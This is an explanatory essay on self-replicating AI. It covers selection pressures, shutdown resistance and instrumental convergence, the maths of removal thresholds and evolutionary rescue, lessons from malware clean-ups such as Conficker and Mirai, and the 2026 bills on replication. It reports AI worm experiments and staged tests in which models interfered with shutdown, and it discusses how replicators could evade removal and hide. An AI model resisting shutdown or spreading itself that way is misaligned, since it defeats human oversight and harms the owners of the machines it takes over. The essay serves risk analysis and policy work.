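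So an outbreak might use machines heavily at first and more lightly later, but selection would not necessarily make it harmless. The outcome also depends on whether owners notice. If nobody ever checked the machines and every copy lasted 200 days, the heavy user would make 50 copies and the moderate one 20. Selection is therefore more likely to favour opportunism on neglected devices, such as cheap television boxes, than on company servers where staff watch the load.

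A replicator might instead survive by being useful. If it kept an old television box running smoothly and blocked other malware, an owner who discovered it might decide to keep it. This is a real alternative to opportunism, but the owner's approval would make the replicator harder to get rid of. A copy that goes unnoticed because it uses little electricity is also harder to shut down. Harmlessness therefore counts against the claim about resources much more than against the claim about shutdown.

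Selection for usefulness also depends on owners being able to check the work. If they can't tell a copy that does helpful work from one that only appears to, the second saves effort and can reproduce sooner. In the token market, agents kept submitting answers long after most of the answers were wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by the sceptics' society The NESS (2026), make the stronger claim that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Results from Tierra support the claim about cheating and parasitism, but Tierra also produced cooperators and harmless parasites.

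bturtel imagines a more elaborate way to lie low, in which hidden programs nudge people into building more computing power. The lying low is plausible. The nudging is less so, because a copy that spent effort on persuading people would share the new data centres with all the copies that hadn't bothered. Selection would favour the ones that saved the effort, unless the persuaders and their close relatives got most of the benefit.

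The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, which would be an extreme form of mutual benefit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two microbes that led to complex cells. The idea is speculative, and it would do little to ease worries about shutdown, since neither partner in such a merger can easily do without the other.

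### The record of computer viruses

Computer viruses and worms have spread in the wild since the 1980s, and Boudry calls them a natural experiment in self-propagating software. They had billions of machines to infect, yet they didn't take over the internet. If selection made self-copying programs steadily take more resources and become harder to remove, one might expect to see signs of it by now.

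The experiment is less informative than it looks, because viruses have had little chance to evolve by themselves. Boudry describes them as "constantly mutating", while he and Friederich earlier wrote that most have no source of mutations. The two claims differ largely over who makes the changes. Malware changes all the time, but mostly because people write new versions. Some viruses alter their own code, as Boudry says, but programmers designed them to change their appearance while doing the same things. If every copy has a different disguise, a copy that evades detection because of its disguise doesn't pass that advantage on to its offspring.

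A defender of the selection argument can therefore reply that viruses lacked a way of producing useful variation. Lehman and colleagues' contrast between viruses and Tierra supports this reply. Ray designed Tierra's programs, which resembled computer viruses, to evolve easily, whereas a random change to a virus is far more likely to break it than to give it a new ability. Malware authors also have good reason to prevent such changes, since they may lose control of a botnet that evolves.

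A language model could remove the technical obstacle because it can rewrite instructions so that they still work, as it did for every agent in the simulated market, and can try changes that are likely to help. So the lack of evolution among computer viruses is weak evidence about replicators that edit and pass on their own instructions, though it remains good evidence about a replicator that installs the same model with the same prompt every time.

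One of Boudry's readers observed that every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it, so a feral AI would be in constant conflict with computer security. This conflict would limit how much computing power it could take, but would also select for resistance to shutdown.

### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

An AI system might resist shutdown even without selection. AI safety researchers often argue that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, because a switched-off system can't achieve anything. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Researchers call the idea instrumental convergence.

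An AI system could resist shutdown just because it compares the likely results of its actions. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task if nobody stops it, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will. Its chance of finishing is then 72%. If it can block the shutdown with no downside, its chance rises to 90%. An agent that picks the action most likely to complete the task would therefore block the shutdown, even without a fear of death or ancestors that competed to survive. It would not do so if its goal gave enough weight to obeying its operators, or if it never considered shutdown.

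Boudry finds this argument weak and speculative. He says evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next, including a deep urge to survive, whereas software has narrow targets that people give it. A language model, for example, does nothing without a request. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come from programming or from a long history of blind selection.

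One reader tried to persuade Boudry with the example of a child whose parents punish it for taking cookies. The child learns to avoid getting caught but still wants the cookies. Boudry answered that the child wanted them only because evolution had given it an appetite. The reader replied that training can produce something like wanting, because the systems that perform best on hard tasks will be those that really pursue the result.

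The coffee argument applies to an agent while it has a task, even if it has no survival drive, and Boudry is right that intelligence alone need not bring such a drive. People increasingly give agents long tasks and the means to act on them. It is less clear how consistently current agents consider the effects of their own shutdown. In staged tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but nobody had selected those models over generations for leaving more copies. Boudry suggests that such alarming behaviour may instead occur because a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story.

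Resistance to shutdown that comes from a system's goals can appear in the first system, and it should vary with the task and with whether the system understands that it may be stopped. Resistance that comes from selection should start out rare and become more common over generations. It could also take forms that involve no understanding, such as using less electricity.

Resistance to shutdown that comes from a system's goals and resistance that comes from selection also call for different remedies. A developer might deal with goal-based resistance by training the system to accept shutdown, and preventing it from copying itself would not help. In a population of replicators, that training would work only as long as the copies retained its effects.

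Self-replicating AIs might not easily lose a tendency to accept shutdown. In a simulation called Aevol, digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers raised the cost of releasing it, most populations soon stopped, but some consistently continued. Lehman and colleagues report that in those populations the genes for helping often overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so most mutations that removed the helping genes also damaged the essential ones. If a model's acceptance of shutdown depended on the same weights as the skills it needed to copy itself, it would be similarly hard for selection to remove that acceptance without damaging those skills. But if it depended on a sentence in the prompt, a single edit could remove it.

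## How hard a replicating population would be to switch off

An operator can stop an ordinary AI service by shutting down the servers or closing the account that pays for them. A population of self-replicating systems on other people's machines has no such account. Deleting one copy frees one machine, but the other copies keep replicating. The argument's fifth premise is that this would make the result hard to reverse.

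Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, that before long nobody could stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Anthropic's claim is weaker. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the company thinks replicators would be hard to shut down because they have no central off switch, but expects them to replicate slowly. Their replication speed greatly affects how hard they are to remove.

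### The removal threshold

Without a central switch, a population shrinks only if people remove copies faster than the copies make new ones. If every copy makes one more per generation, the population doubles, so defenders must remove more than half of it each generation to shrink it. If they remove 49%, it still grows by 2% each generation. If they remove 60%, each copy leaves 0.8 copies on average, and a population of 10,000 falls below one after 42 generations, or seven months if a generation takes five days. Removing 90% takes six generations, or about a month.

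More generally, if each copy makes b new ones per generation, defenders must remove more than b / (1 + b) of the population each generation to shrink it. That threshold is two-thirds if each copy makes two new ones, and 90% if each makes nine.

Equivalently, the population shrinks if defenders remove half the existing copies in less time than the population would take to double without interference. For example, a population that doubles every 20 days will decline if defenders remove more than about 16% of the copies every five days.

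The worm built at Toronto gives some idea of how fast a replicator could spread. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common weaknesses. It copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, or one doubling every 38 hours, and the longest chain of copies had seven generations. Nobody was removing copies, so it would probably spread more slowly on a defended network.

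Guan and colleagues note that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it. But its weaker machines rely on those with a GPU, so defenders could concentrate on cleaning the GPU machines faster than the worm gained new ones.

Average removal rates can also mislead, because a population can grow even when the average is above the threshold. Suppose half of 10,000 copies are on networks where defenders remove 90% per generation, and the other half are on networks where they remove only 30%. The average is 60% at first, but the second half grows by 40% per generation, and after five generations there are about 27,000 copies in all. Defenders would have to exceed the threshold on nearly every network where the copies can run, including neglected ones.

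### Evolutionary rescue

A shrinking population can recover if a resistant variant appears before the last copy is gone. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. The term comes from conservation, where recovery is the goal, but Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, point out that the same thing happens when an infection becomes resistant to the drug meant to eradicate it. Trying to shut down a population of replicators would be more like treating an infection, because the aim would be to prevent recovery.

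The chance that a new variant rescues the population is approximately

P = 1 − exp(−u × e × C)

where u is the chance that a newly made copy is resistant, e is the chance that a resistant copy establishes a lasting line of descendants, and C is the number of copies made during the decline. This is a simplified form of a result used by Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*. They count C by assuming that each generation replaces the one before. If each copy leaves 0.8 copies, a population of 10,000 is followed by generations of 8,000, 6,400, 5,120 and so on, which add up to 40,000. With N copies at the start and W left by each, C = N × W / (1 − W).

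Suppose that u is 0.00001 and e is 0.5. Both numbers are invented.

| Copies at the start | Removed per generation | Generations until fewer than one is left | Copies made during the decline (C) | Chance of rescue (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 42 | 40,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 6 | 2,500 | 1% |
| 133,000 | 60% | 53 | 532,000 | 93% |
| 133,000 | 90% | 8 | 33,250 | 15% |

Removing 60% of copies per generation shrinks the population, but so slowly that a resistant variant has many chances to appear. Removing 90% leaves far fewer chances. Starting early matters as much. The larger population is the number of copies that Anthropic estimated a botnet of Kimwolf's size could carry, and 10,000 copies that double every five days would reach it in 19 days. If defenders remove 60% per generation, waiting those 19 days would raise the chance of rescue from 18% to 93%.

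Defenders might not notice that an evolutionary rescue was under way. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes how the size of a rescued population follows a U-shaped curve, because the ordinary type declines while the resistant type is still too rare to make up the difference. Suppose that defenders remove 60% of ordinary copies per generation but only 20% of resistant ones, and that one of the original 10,000 copies is resistant. After 60 days the total has fallen by 90%, to about 970. By day 100 it is back above 10,000. Defenders who counted only infected machines might scale back their effort on day 60, when 29% of the remaining copies were already resistant. Testing a sample of the survivors for resistance would give better warning than counting them.

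In that example, the resistant copy was there from the start. Orr and Unckless show that existing variants are more likely than new ones to rescue a population if their starting share is larger than u / r, where r is the fraction by which the ordinary type shrinks each generation. With u at 0.00001 and r at 0.2, the threshold is one in 20,000, so a single resistant copy among 10,000 would be more likely to rescue the population than all the new variants combined. If e is 0.5, that copy has an even chance of rescuing the population, however quickly the ordinary copies disappear.

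More of the same treatment is therefore little use against a variant that already resists it. A second, unrelated method would help. If resistance to each method arises independently in one copy in 100,000, only one copy in ten billion will resist both by chance. Doctors combine drugs against HIV for this reason. Alexander and colleagues note that one change to the virus's genome is often enough for resistance to a single drug, and that an untreated patient's body produces every possible single change many times a day.

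### What the formula leaves out

The chance that a copy is resistant could be very different from the invented figure. A system that always installs the same model with the same instructions would produce almost no new variants, and so would have almost no chance of rescue. If agents rewrote their own instructions and one rewrite in 1,000 produced resistance, the chance of rescue in the most favourable row of the table would rise from 1% to 71%. The formula also leaves out several other things:

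- Originals usually survive alongside their copies. If C includes every new copy made before each round of removal, it comes to 50,000 for 60% removal and 12,500 for 90%. With the same u and e, the chances of rescue become 22% and 6%.
- There may be only a few ways to resist. Wahl and Campos found that the average chance of rescue is always lower when the population can draw on only a limited set of mutations, partly because the same ones keep recurring.
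- Resistance might take several changes, each useless without the others. The formula assumes that one is enough.
- Defenders can change their methods, and agents can learn from one another. The formula holds the removal rates fixed and treats each line of copies separately.

Copies might also depend on one another. In the simulations in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, populations that needed cooperation had only a limited time in which a variant could save them. If they needed too many cooperators, even a rare variant that appeared as soon as the trouble began could not save them, because it could not become numerous enough in time. A replicator whose weak machines use the computing power of stronger ones might have the same problem. A tougher version of the program on a television box would not work as an agent for long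 if the machines that did its reasoning were gone.

Some of these omissions make the result too high and others make it too low, so the percentages are not forecasts. The conclusion that early and thorough removal helps is more reliable, because C grows in proportion to the starting population and rises steeply as the removal rate falls toward the threshold. At 51% removal, 10,000 copies would make another 490,000 before they died out.

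### How clean-ups of earlier malware went

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, shows that a botnet can be disabled without being removed. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a working group, which seized or blocked the addresses where infected machines looked for instructions. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a report for the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, describes nearly a year of containment work. This work cut most of the machines off from the worm's owners, but it did not delete the worm, which continued to spread. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported that well over six million machines still had the worm in April 2010.

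Machines infected with the Conficker worm kept trying to contact its former operators, and the Conficker Working Group's servers recorded the attempts. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used nearly six years of these records to follow the decline in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a population of six million would take more than 33 years to fall to one. Six years after the working group neutralised the botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected.

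Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to tell people about infections and help them clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries than elsewhere. Internet providers may have thought that a botnet without owners was not worth paying to clean up. But the machines were still vulnerable. Depending on how the researchers counted, between 6% and 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records.

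Conficker's survival is strong evidence that a self-copying program can last for years with nobody in charge of it. It survived without evolving, mainly because the owners of infected machines didn't know or didn't act. Its survival is weaker evidence of danger, since the remaining copies did little by themselves. The patch also blocked the worm's main way of spreading to any machine that installed it. One patch would do less against the Toronto worm, which in tests used three weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended.

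Mirai, malware that infected cameras, routers and other household devices, was much easier to remove. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a European internet provider that compared ways of getting customers to clean infected devices. The researchers randomly assigned some customers to quarantine, which blocked nearly all websites and showed cleaning instructions. Others received the instructions only by email, and a control group received nothing for 14 days. The researchers also tracked business customers, who received no notices.

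| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The groups were small. After 14 days, about three quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of those who received no notice. The advantage of quarantine over no notice was statistically significant, but email had no visible effect.

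Many devices became clean without any notice to the customer, partly because restarting a device removed Mirai. Restarted devices should still have been open to reinfection, and in the laboratory vulnerable devices were reinfected within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only five were seen with Mirai again in a later five-month period. The researchers could not fully explain this.

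After five days, 60% of the customers who were not notified and 88% of those in quarantine were no longer infected, close to the two removal rates in the rescue example. A replicating population that doubled every five days, and whose copies disappeared whenever a device restarted, would therefore tend to shrink in homes like these, even if nobody told the owners. If it doubled every 38 hours, as the Toronto worm did in its tests, it would probably grow faster than ordinary restarts removed it, but not faster than quarantine did. The comparison is rough, because the worm's test network included servers and workstations as well as household devices. Setting up a small model on cheap television boxes took 28 to 51 hours in Anthropic's tests, which would leave a copy little time to reproduce if it typically lasted 66 hours.

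However, quarantine works only on infections the provider knows about. On a typical day, the reports the provider relied on listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers detected by monitoring unused parts of the internet. If defenders clean 92% of the infections they know about but know about only a tenth, they remove 9% of the total. Removal would also be slower if a replicator survived a restart or ran on devices that people rarely switch off. Business customers' infections lasted three times as long as those in the group that received no notice, perhaps because businesses rarely switch off their devices.

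Quarantine also costs providers money and annoys customers, so providers have little reason to use it widely. Although removing infections from individual homes worked well, a later study, *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, still describes Mirai's relatives as among the dominant malware families on connected devices.

Kimwolf, the botnet that Anthropic used to estimate the size of a possible fleet, is the closest match in hardware, since it also ran mostly on cheap Android boxes. Cybernews puts it at more than 1.8 million devices, and La Nouvelle Tribune at more than two million. These figures show how many such boxes a botnet can reach, but not how quickly infections are removed. Mirai infections cleared quickly on their own, but that may be a poor guide to these boxes if their owners leave them plugged in for months. Kimwolf was at least easy to see at its largest, when it briefly ranked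 above Google on a chart of the most popular websites.

### Money, computing power and hiding

In 2024, METR analysed the threat of rogue replication by considering how AIs might earn revenue, obtain computing power and hide from the authorities. The 2026 experiments have changed how much each of these limits a replicator.

A population that pays its own expenses needs revenue, which leaves records with banks and customers. The Toronto worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. Cutting off payments would not stop a replicator of this kind. A personality self-replicator, however, still has to pay for a model or steal access to one.

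TechRadar mentions that a worm could sell its model's output on a freelancing site. A worm running on television boxes would not earn much. Anthropic's group of 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day, which would bring in 34 cents a day at a generous ten dollars per million tokens. Such a population would have to run on stolen machines, because it couldn't afford to rent better ones.

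Computing power has become less of an obstacle to copying. In spring 2025, the leading models that AISI tested still struggled to install themselves on new machines. A year later, models that fit on a single GPU were doing so in test networks. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models, which could reason well enough but lacked knowledge of particular systems. Their software supplied that knowledge as the worm needed it. This weakens the assumption that a dangerous replicator must carry a model too large for ordinary machines.

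Even two million hijacked household devices would have little computing power between them, so hardware would still limit what a population could do. A replicator that spread through data centres would have far more computing power, but the owners of those machines pay large electricity bills and employ people to monitor the load.

Bandwidth limits how quickly and how secretly a population can copy itself. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 copies would have to move 180 terabytes to double their number. Large transfers may stand out on a monitored company network, as experts told Live Science. On a home connection, 18 gigabytes is harder to pick out because it is about as much as a few hours of very high-definition video, although a television box doesn't normally upload that much data. Anthropic expects replicators to face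 a trade-off between speed and stealth, TechRadar reports. This trade-off helps defenders, because fast copying is easier to notice and slow copying lowers the rate of removal needed to shrink the population.

Hiding is the least tested of METR's concerns. A population that rented servers would have to keep the authorities from tracing them, while one on neglected devices may only need owners who never check. The Toronto worm's designers deliberately gave it no features for concealing itself, so its success is not evidence about whether security staff would have caught it. Jamieson O'Reilly argues that even moderate monitoring would make such worms look less frightening. That is a fair criticism of what the laboratory results imply for companies, but it is less reassuring about homes. Çetin and colleagues note that there is no public record of who owns an infected household device, so outsiders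 usually cannot contact the owner. The internet provider can, but it may not know which device is infected.

Defenders can also prevent infections. TechRadar lists a ban on default passwords, which Britain already has, along with automatic updates and longer support periods. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their system to find and fix weaknesses, and isolating parts of a network from one another. Measures like these reduce the number of machines a copy can reach. If they halved the number of new copies each copy makes per generation, from one to a half, the removal threshold would fall from 50% to 33%. Cleaning up one outbreak could not prevent someone from using the same public weights to start a second, but these measures would still be in place if that happened.

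## What a prohibition would forbid

Supporters of a ban want to prevent the first outbreak of self-replicating AI rather than clean up after it. But when they say "ban self-replicating AI", they can mean at least five different rules, and a company that obeyed one could easily break another.

### One coding model, five rules

Suppose a company trains a model to write and repair software. The company did not intend it to replicate, and no customer has used it for that. But when testers put it in an ordinary harness and tell it to copy itself onto a vulnerable server, it succeeds in a third of trials, about as often as the better of the two Qwen models Palisade Research tested.

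| Rule | What it forbids | Is the coding model legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Act rule | An AI system copying itself without approval | Yes, until it makes an unapproved copy |
| Purpose rule | Building a system so that it will replicate | Yes |
| Capability rule | Building or keeping a system that is able to replicate | No |
| Release rule | Publishing the weights of a system that is able to replicate | Only if the company keeps the weights private |
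| Approval rule | Making any copy of an AI system without permission | Yes, but every copy needs permission |

The act rule interferes least with ordinary software. But a court can't punish a program, so the rule would have to make somebody responsible for the copy, such as the developer, the user who set the task or the person whose account paid for it. It would also have to say whose approval counts. A user who tells the model to spread over other people's television boxes has approved every copy, but without the consent of the boxes' owners. An agent that rents a server for its own copy may have the hosting company's consent but not that of the agent's owner. If the argument's fifth premise is true and replicators are hard to remove, punishment after the first copy would come too late to undo the damage, though the threat of it might make people more careful.

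The purpose rule would cover a criminal who gave the coding model a harness and instructions for spreading. It would also cover Palisade and the Toronto researchers, who built replicators in order to study them, unless lawmakers wrote an exception for research. It would not cover a model that copied itself during another task, for instance because two copies would finish sooner than one. Purpose can also be hard to prove, because software that installs models on remote servers is useful both to a worm's author and to any company that manages many machines.

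The company breaks the capability rule as soon as it finishes training the model. It could not easily remove the ability to self-replicate, because, as the Fudan group found, that ability tends to come with skill at reasoning and following instructions, which its customers pay for. Regulators would also need a standard test and a pass mark. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten trials in a row, so it might be legal after one round of testing and illegal after the next. The result would also depend on the harness, so a model could become illegal without any change to its weights if somebody published a better harness.

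The release rule would also need a test, but a wrong result would do less harm, since the company could still sell access to the model. The rule targets weight-based replicators. It would not stop a personality self-replicator from buying access like any other customer, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Unlike the act rule, the approval rule covers copies that people make as well as those that AI systems make. Under a strict reading, an engineer would need permission to put the coding model on a second laptop. How much work this would create depends on what counts as permission. If a person had to approve each of the 30,000 agents reportedly working inside Anthropic in August 2026, at 30 seconds each, it would take 250 hours. A single standing permission could cover them all, but if it allowed "as many copies as the work requires", the agents would in effect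 be approving themselves.

### From Asilomar to central control

Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles (2017) is the best-known statement on the subject and one of the mildest. It calls for "strict safety and control measures", rather than a ban, on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It would not cover the coding model, because it applies only to systems designed for that purpose.

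The Beijing statement of March 2024 went much further. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines, one of which was that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

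Taken literally, "able to" makes this a rule about capability, and the coding model breaks it. On a more lenient reading, a system is not able to copy itself if its operator has cut it off from other machines, so the company could comply by improving its security. On either reading, "and assistance" means that approval is not enough, so an agent that copies itself on its owner's instructions but does all the work itself would break the rule. The signatories' rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. That would include a model installing an equally strong rival, but probably not Anthropic's network test, in which the very large GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

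Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU used vaguer language when they agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, their statement drew attention to models that could evade human oversight or act "without explicit human approval or permission". That description would cover an agent that copied itself unasked, but also one that sent an unauthorised email.

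The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly, warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* gives self-replication as an example of what such an agreement might rule out. The organisers' own examples follow the Beijing wording closely and refer to systems "capable of" replicating without human authorisation, so they too describe a capability rule. But these are examples for negotiators, and the call leaves the choice of red lines to governments.

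Support for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* grew from more than 200 prominent figures to more than 300, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The agreement it called for looked unlikely to arrive on time. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a treaty between the United States and China. In early December 2026, he conceded that a comprehensive one would "not happen tomorrow", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

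Robotics researchers had arrived at the approval rule by a different route. In 2021, Gusz Eiben and colleagues considered robots that evolve in the physical world, with each new robot built from a combination of its parents' designs. They favoured centralised reproduction, in which robots could not make offspring by themselves and people could stop the process by closing the facility that built the robots. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 demand for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction applies much the same idea to software.

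Central control over copying suits robots better than AI systems. A robot's offspring needs motors, a frame and something to assemble them, and people can guard the place where that happens. An AI system's offspring needs only a computer with enough memory. Central control would also be incompatible with today's open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one makes a copy without asking. Müller and colleagues' demand therefore includes a rule on releasing models, which would apply even to models that couldn't replicate. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents in the wild. That ban would leave open-weight models legal until somebody turned one into such an agent.

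### What existing law covers

Many countries already forbid the replication that causes most concern, copying onto machines without their owners' permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly impair a computer through an act the offender knows is unauthorised. Making or supplying tools for such attacks is a separate offence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly send out code and intentionally damage other people's computers with it. These laws already work as an act rule for hijacked machines, and the British one includes something close to a purpose rule.

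Both laws require a guilty person. Prosecutors would have one if a user told the coding model to spread, but if the model broke into a server on its own initiative while trying to fix a bug, perhaps nobody would have known about it at the time. The laws also do not stop an agent from copying itself onto a server that somebody has paid for, as a personality self-replicator might.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models copying themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists self-replication among the things that could lead to a loss of control. Loss of control is one of four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess for its most advanced models. The code doesn't forbid a model merely for being able to copy itself, but a company that found its model could do so would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable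 and take precautions if it wasn't. The code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, addresses the problem through its effects. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user in a way that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Under either law, a company could release the coding model if it had followed its published procedures.

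These laws also focus mainly on models larger than those in the scenario that Zhou and Freeman describe. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model with nine billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can designate smaller models individually, but only if it knows about them.

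### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies have tested their models for autonomous replication for several years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* notes. Some also included replication in their safety policies, under which a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights. These policies are a conditional form of the capability rule, because the company may keep the model only if it meets the conditions it has set itself.

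Over time, the three best-known developers gave replication a smaller place:

- Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The next version, in February 2025, dropped it and introduced thresholds for models that might undermine human control by deception.
- Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a warning sign for its next safety level. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a checkpoint for general autonomous skills and a threshold for automating AI research.
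- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put autonomous replication and adaptation among its "research categories", which the company studies without setting thresholds for them.

There is a case for this, because software skills and research ability are easier to measure than replication, and a model that can do a researcher's job can presumably also install a copy of itself. But the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were far from automating AI research, so a policy based only on research ability could miss a small model that can copy itself. These companies can also remove their thresholds, since they set them themselves.

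### The bills of 2026

In the United States, the bill that most clearly mentions replication is an older one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in 2025. It would set up a federal testing programme. Its text, reproduced by congress.wiki, lists "self-replication capabilities" among the behaviours that officials would have to analyse before recommending permanent rules, but it would not ban systems that had them. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill counts open-source release as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the programme by giving a covered model away. The bill also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, which would leave out small models.

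The newer proposals are mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board, and recursive self-improvement.

| Proposal | Replication | Resistance to shutdown | Self-improvement | Superintelligence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Absent from the sponsors' summary | A new agency would oversee removal of the ability | Sponsors say the bill targets it | Permanent ban | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
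| Khanna's bill | Not named, but controls against escape | Ban on models that change their own shutdown controls | Ban until safeguards exist | No separate ban reported | Announced 28 September 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Published 21 September 2026, not binding |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and introduced it almost three weeks later. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that people could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal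 department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it.

A small model that copied itself across television boxes would not be superintelligent by this definition. It might still be illegal, because the bill separately prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. That would cover replicators that break into machines, but it is unclear whether the bill would cover those that rent them. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, whereas MeriTalk (2026) describes such abilities as prohibited outright. A developer might therefore be allowed to repair a model under the first version but not to possess it under the second.

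Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to the selection argument because it would restrict how models change themselves. According to a CNBC report cited in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban models that, on their own, improve themselves recursively or change their core objectives, their containment or their shutdown controls. A replicator that edited its own instructions could produce the variation that natural selection needs, and a ban on changing objectives or shutdown controls would cover some of those edits. The bill would also require licenses to train and deploy frontier models, put independent auditors inside each laboratory and add controls to stop models from escaping onto the internet. Employees who disabled kill switches or containment could face criminal charges.

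A third bill deals only with shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This would help with an agent that runs on the developer's servers or relies on the developer's API from elsewhere, but not with a replicator that runs its own copy of the weights on other people's machines.

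In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also proposed a bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the American and British bills as attempts to ban superintelligence. Bills from backbench MPs seldom become law unless the government supports them.

The American bills also face poor odds. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced theirs, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that members had struggled to agree even on much more modest regulation. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Bills that have not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.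 By November, Casar was talking about a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. In December, Khanna repeated his earlier principles for a treaty with China, which included pauses on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human abilities, mandatory kill switches and auditing, but he did not list replication.

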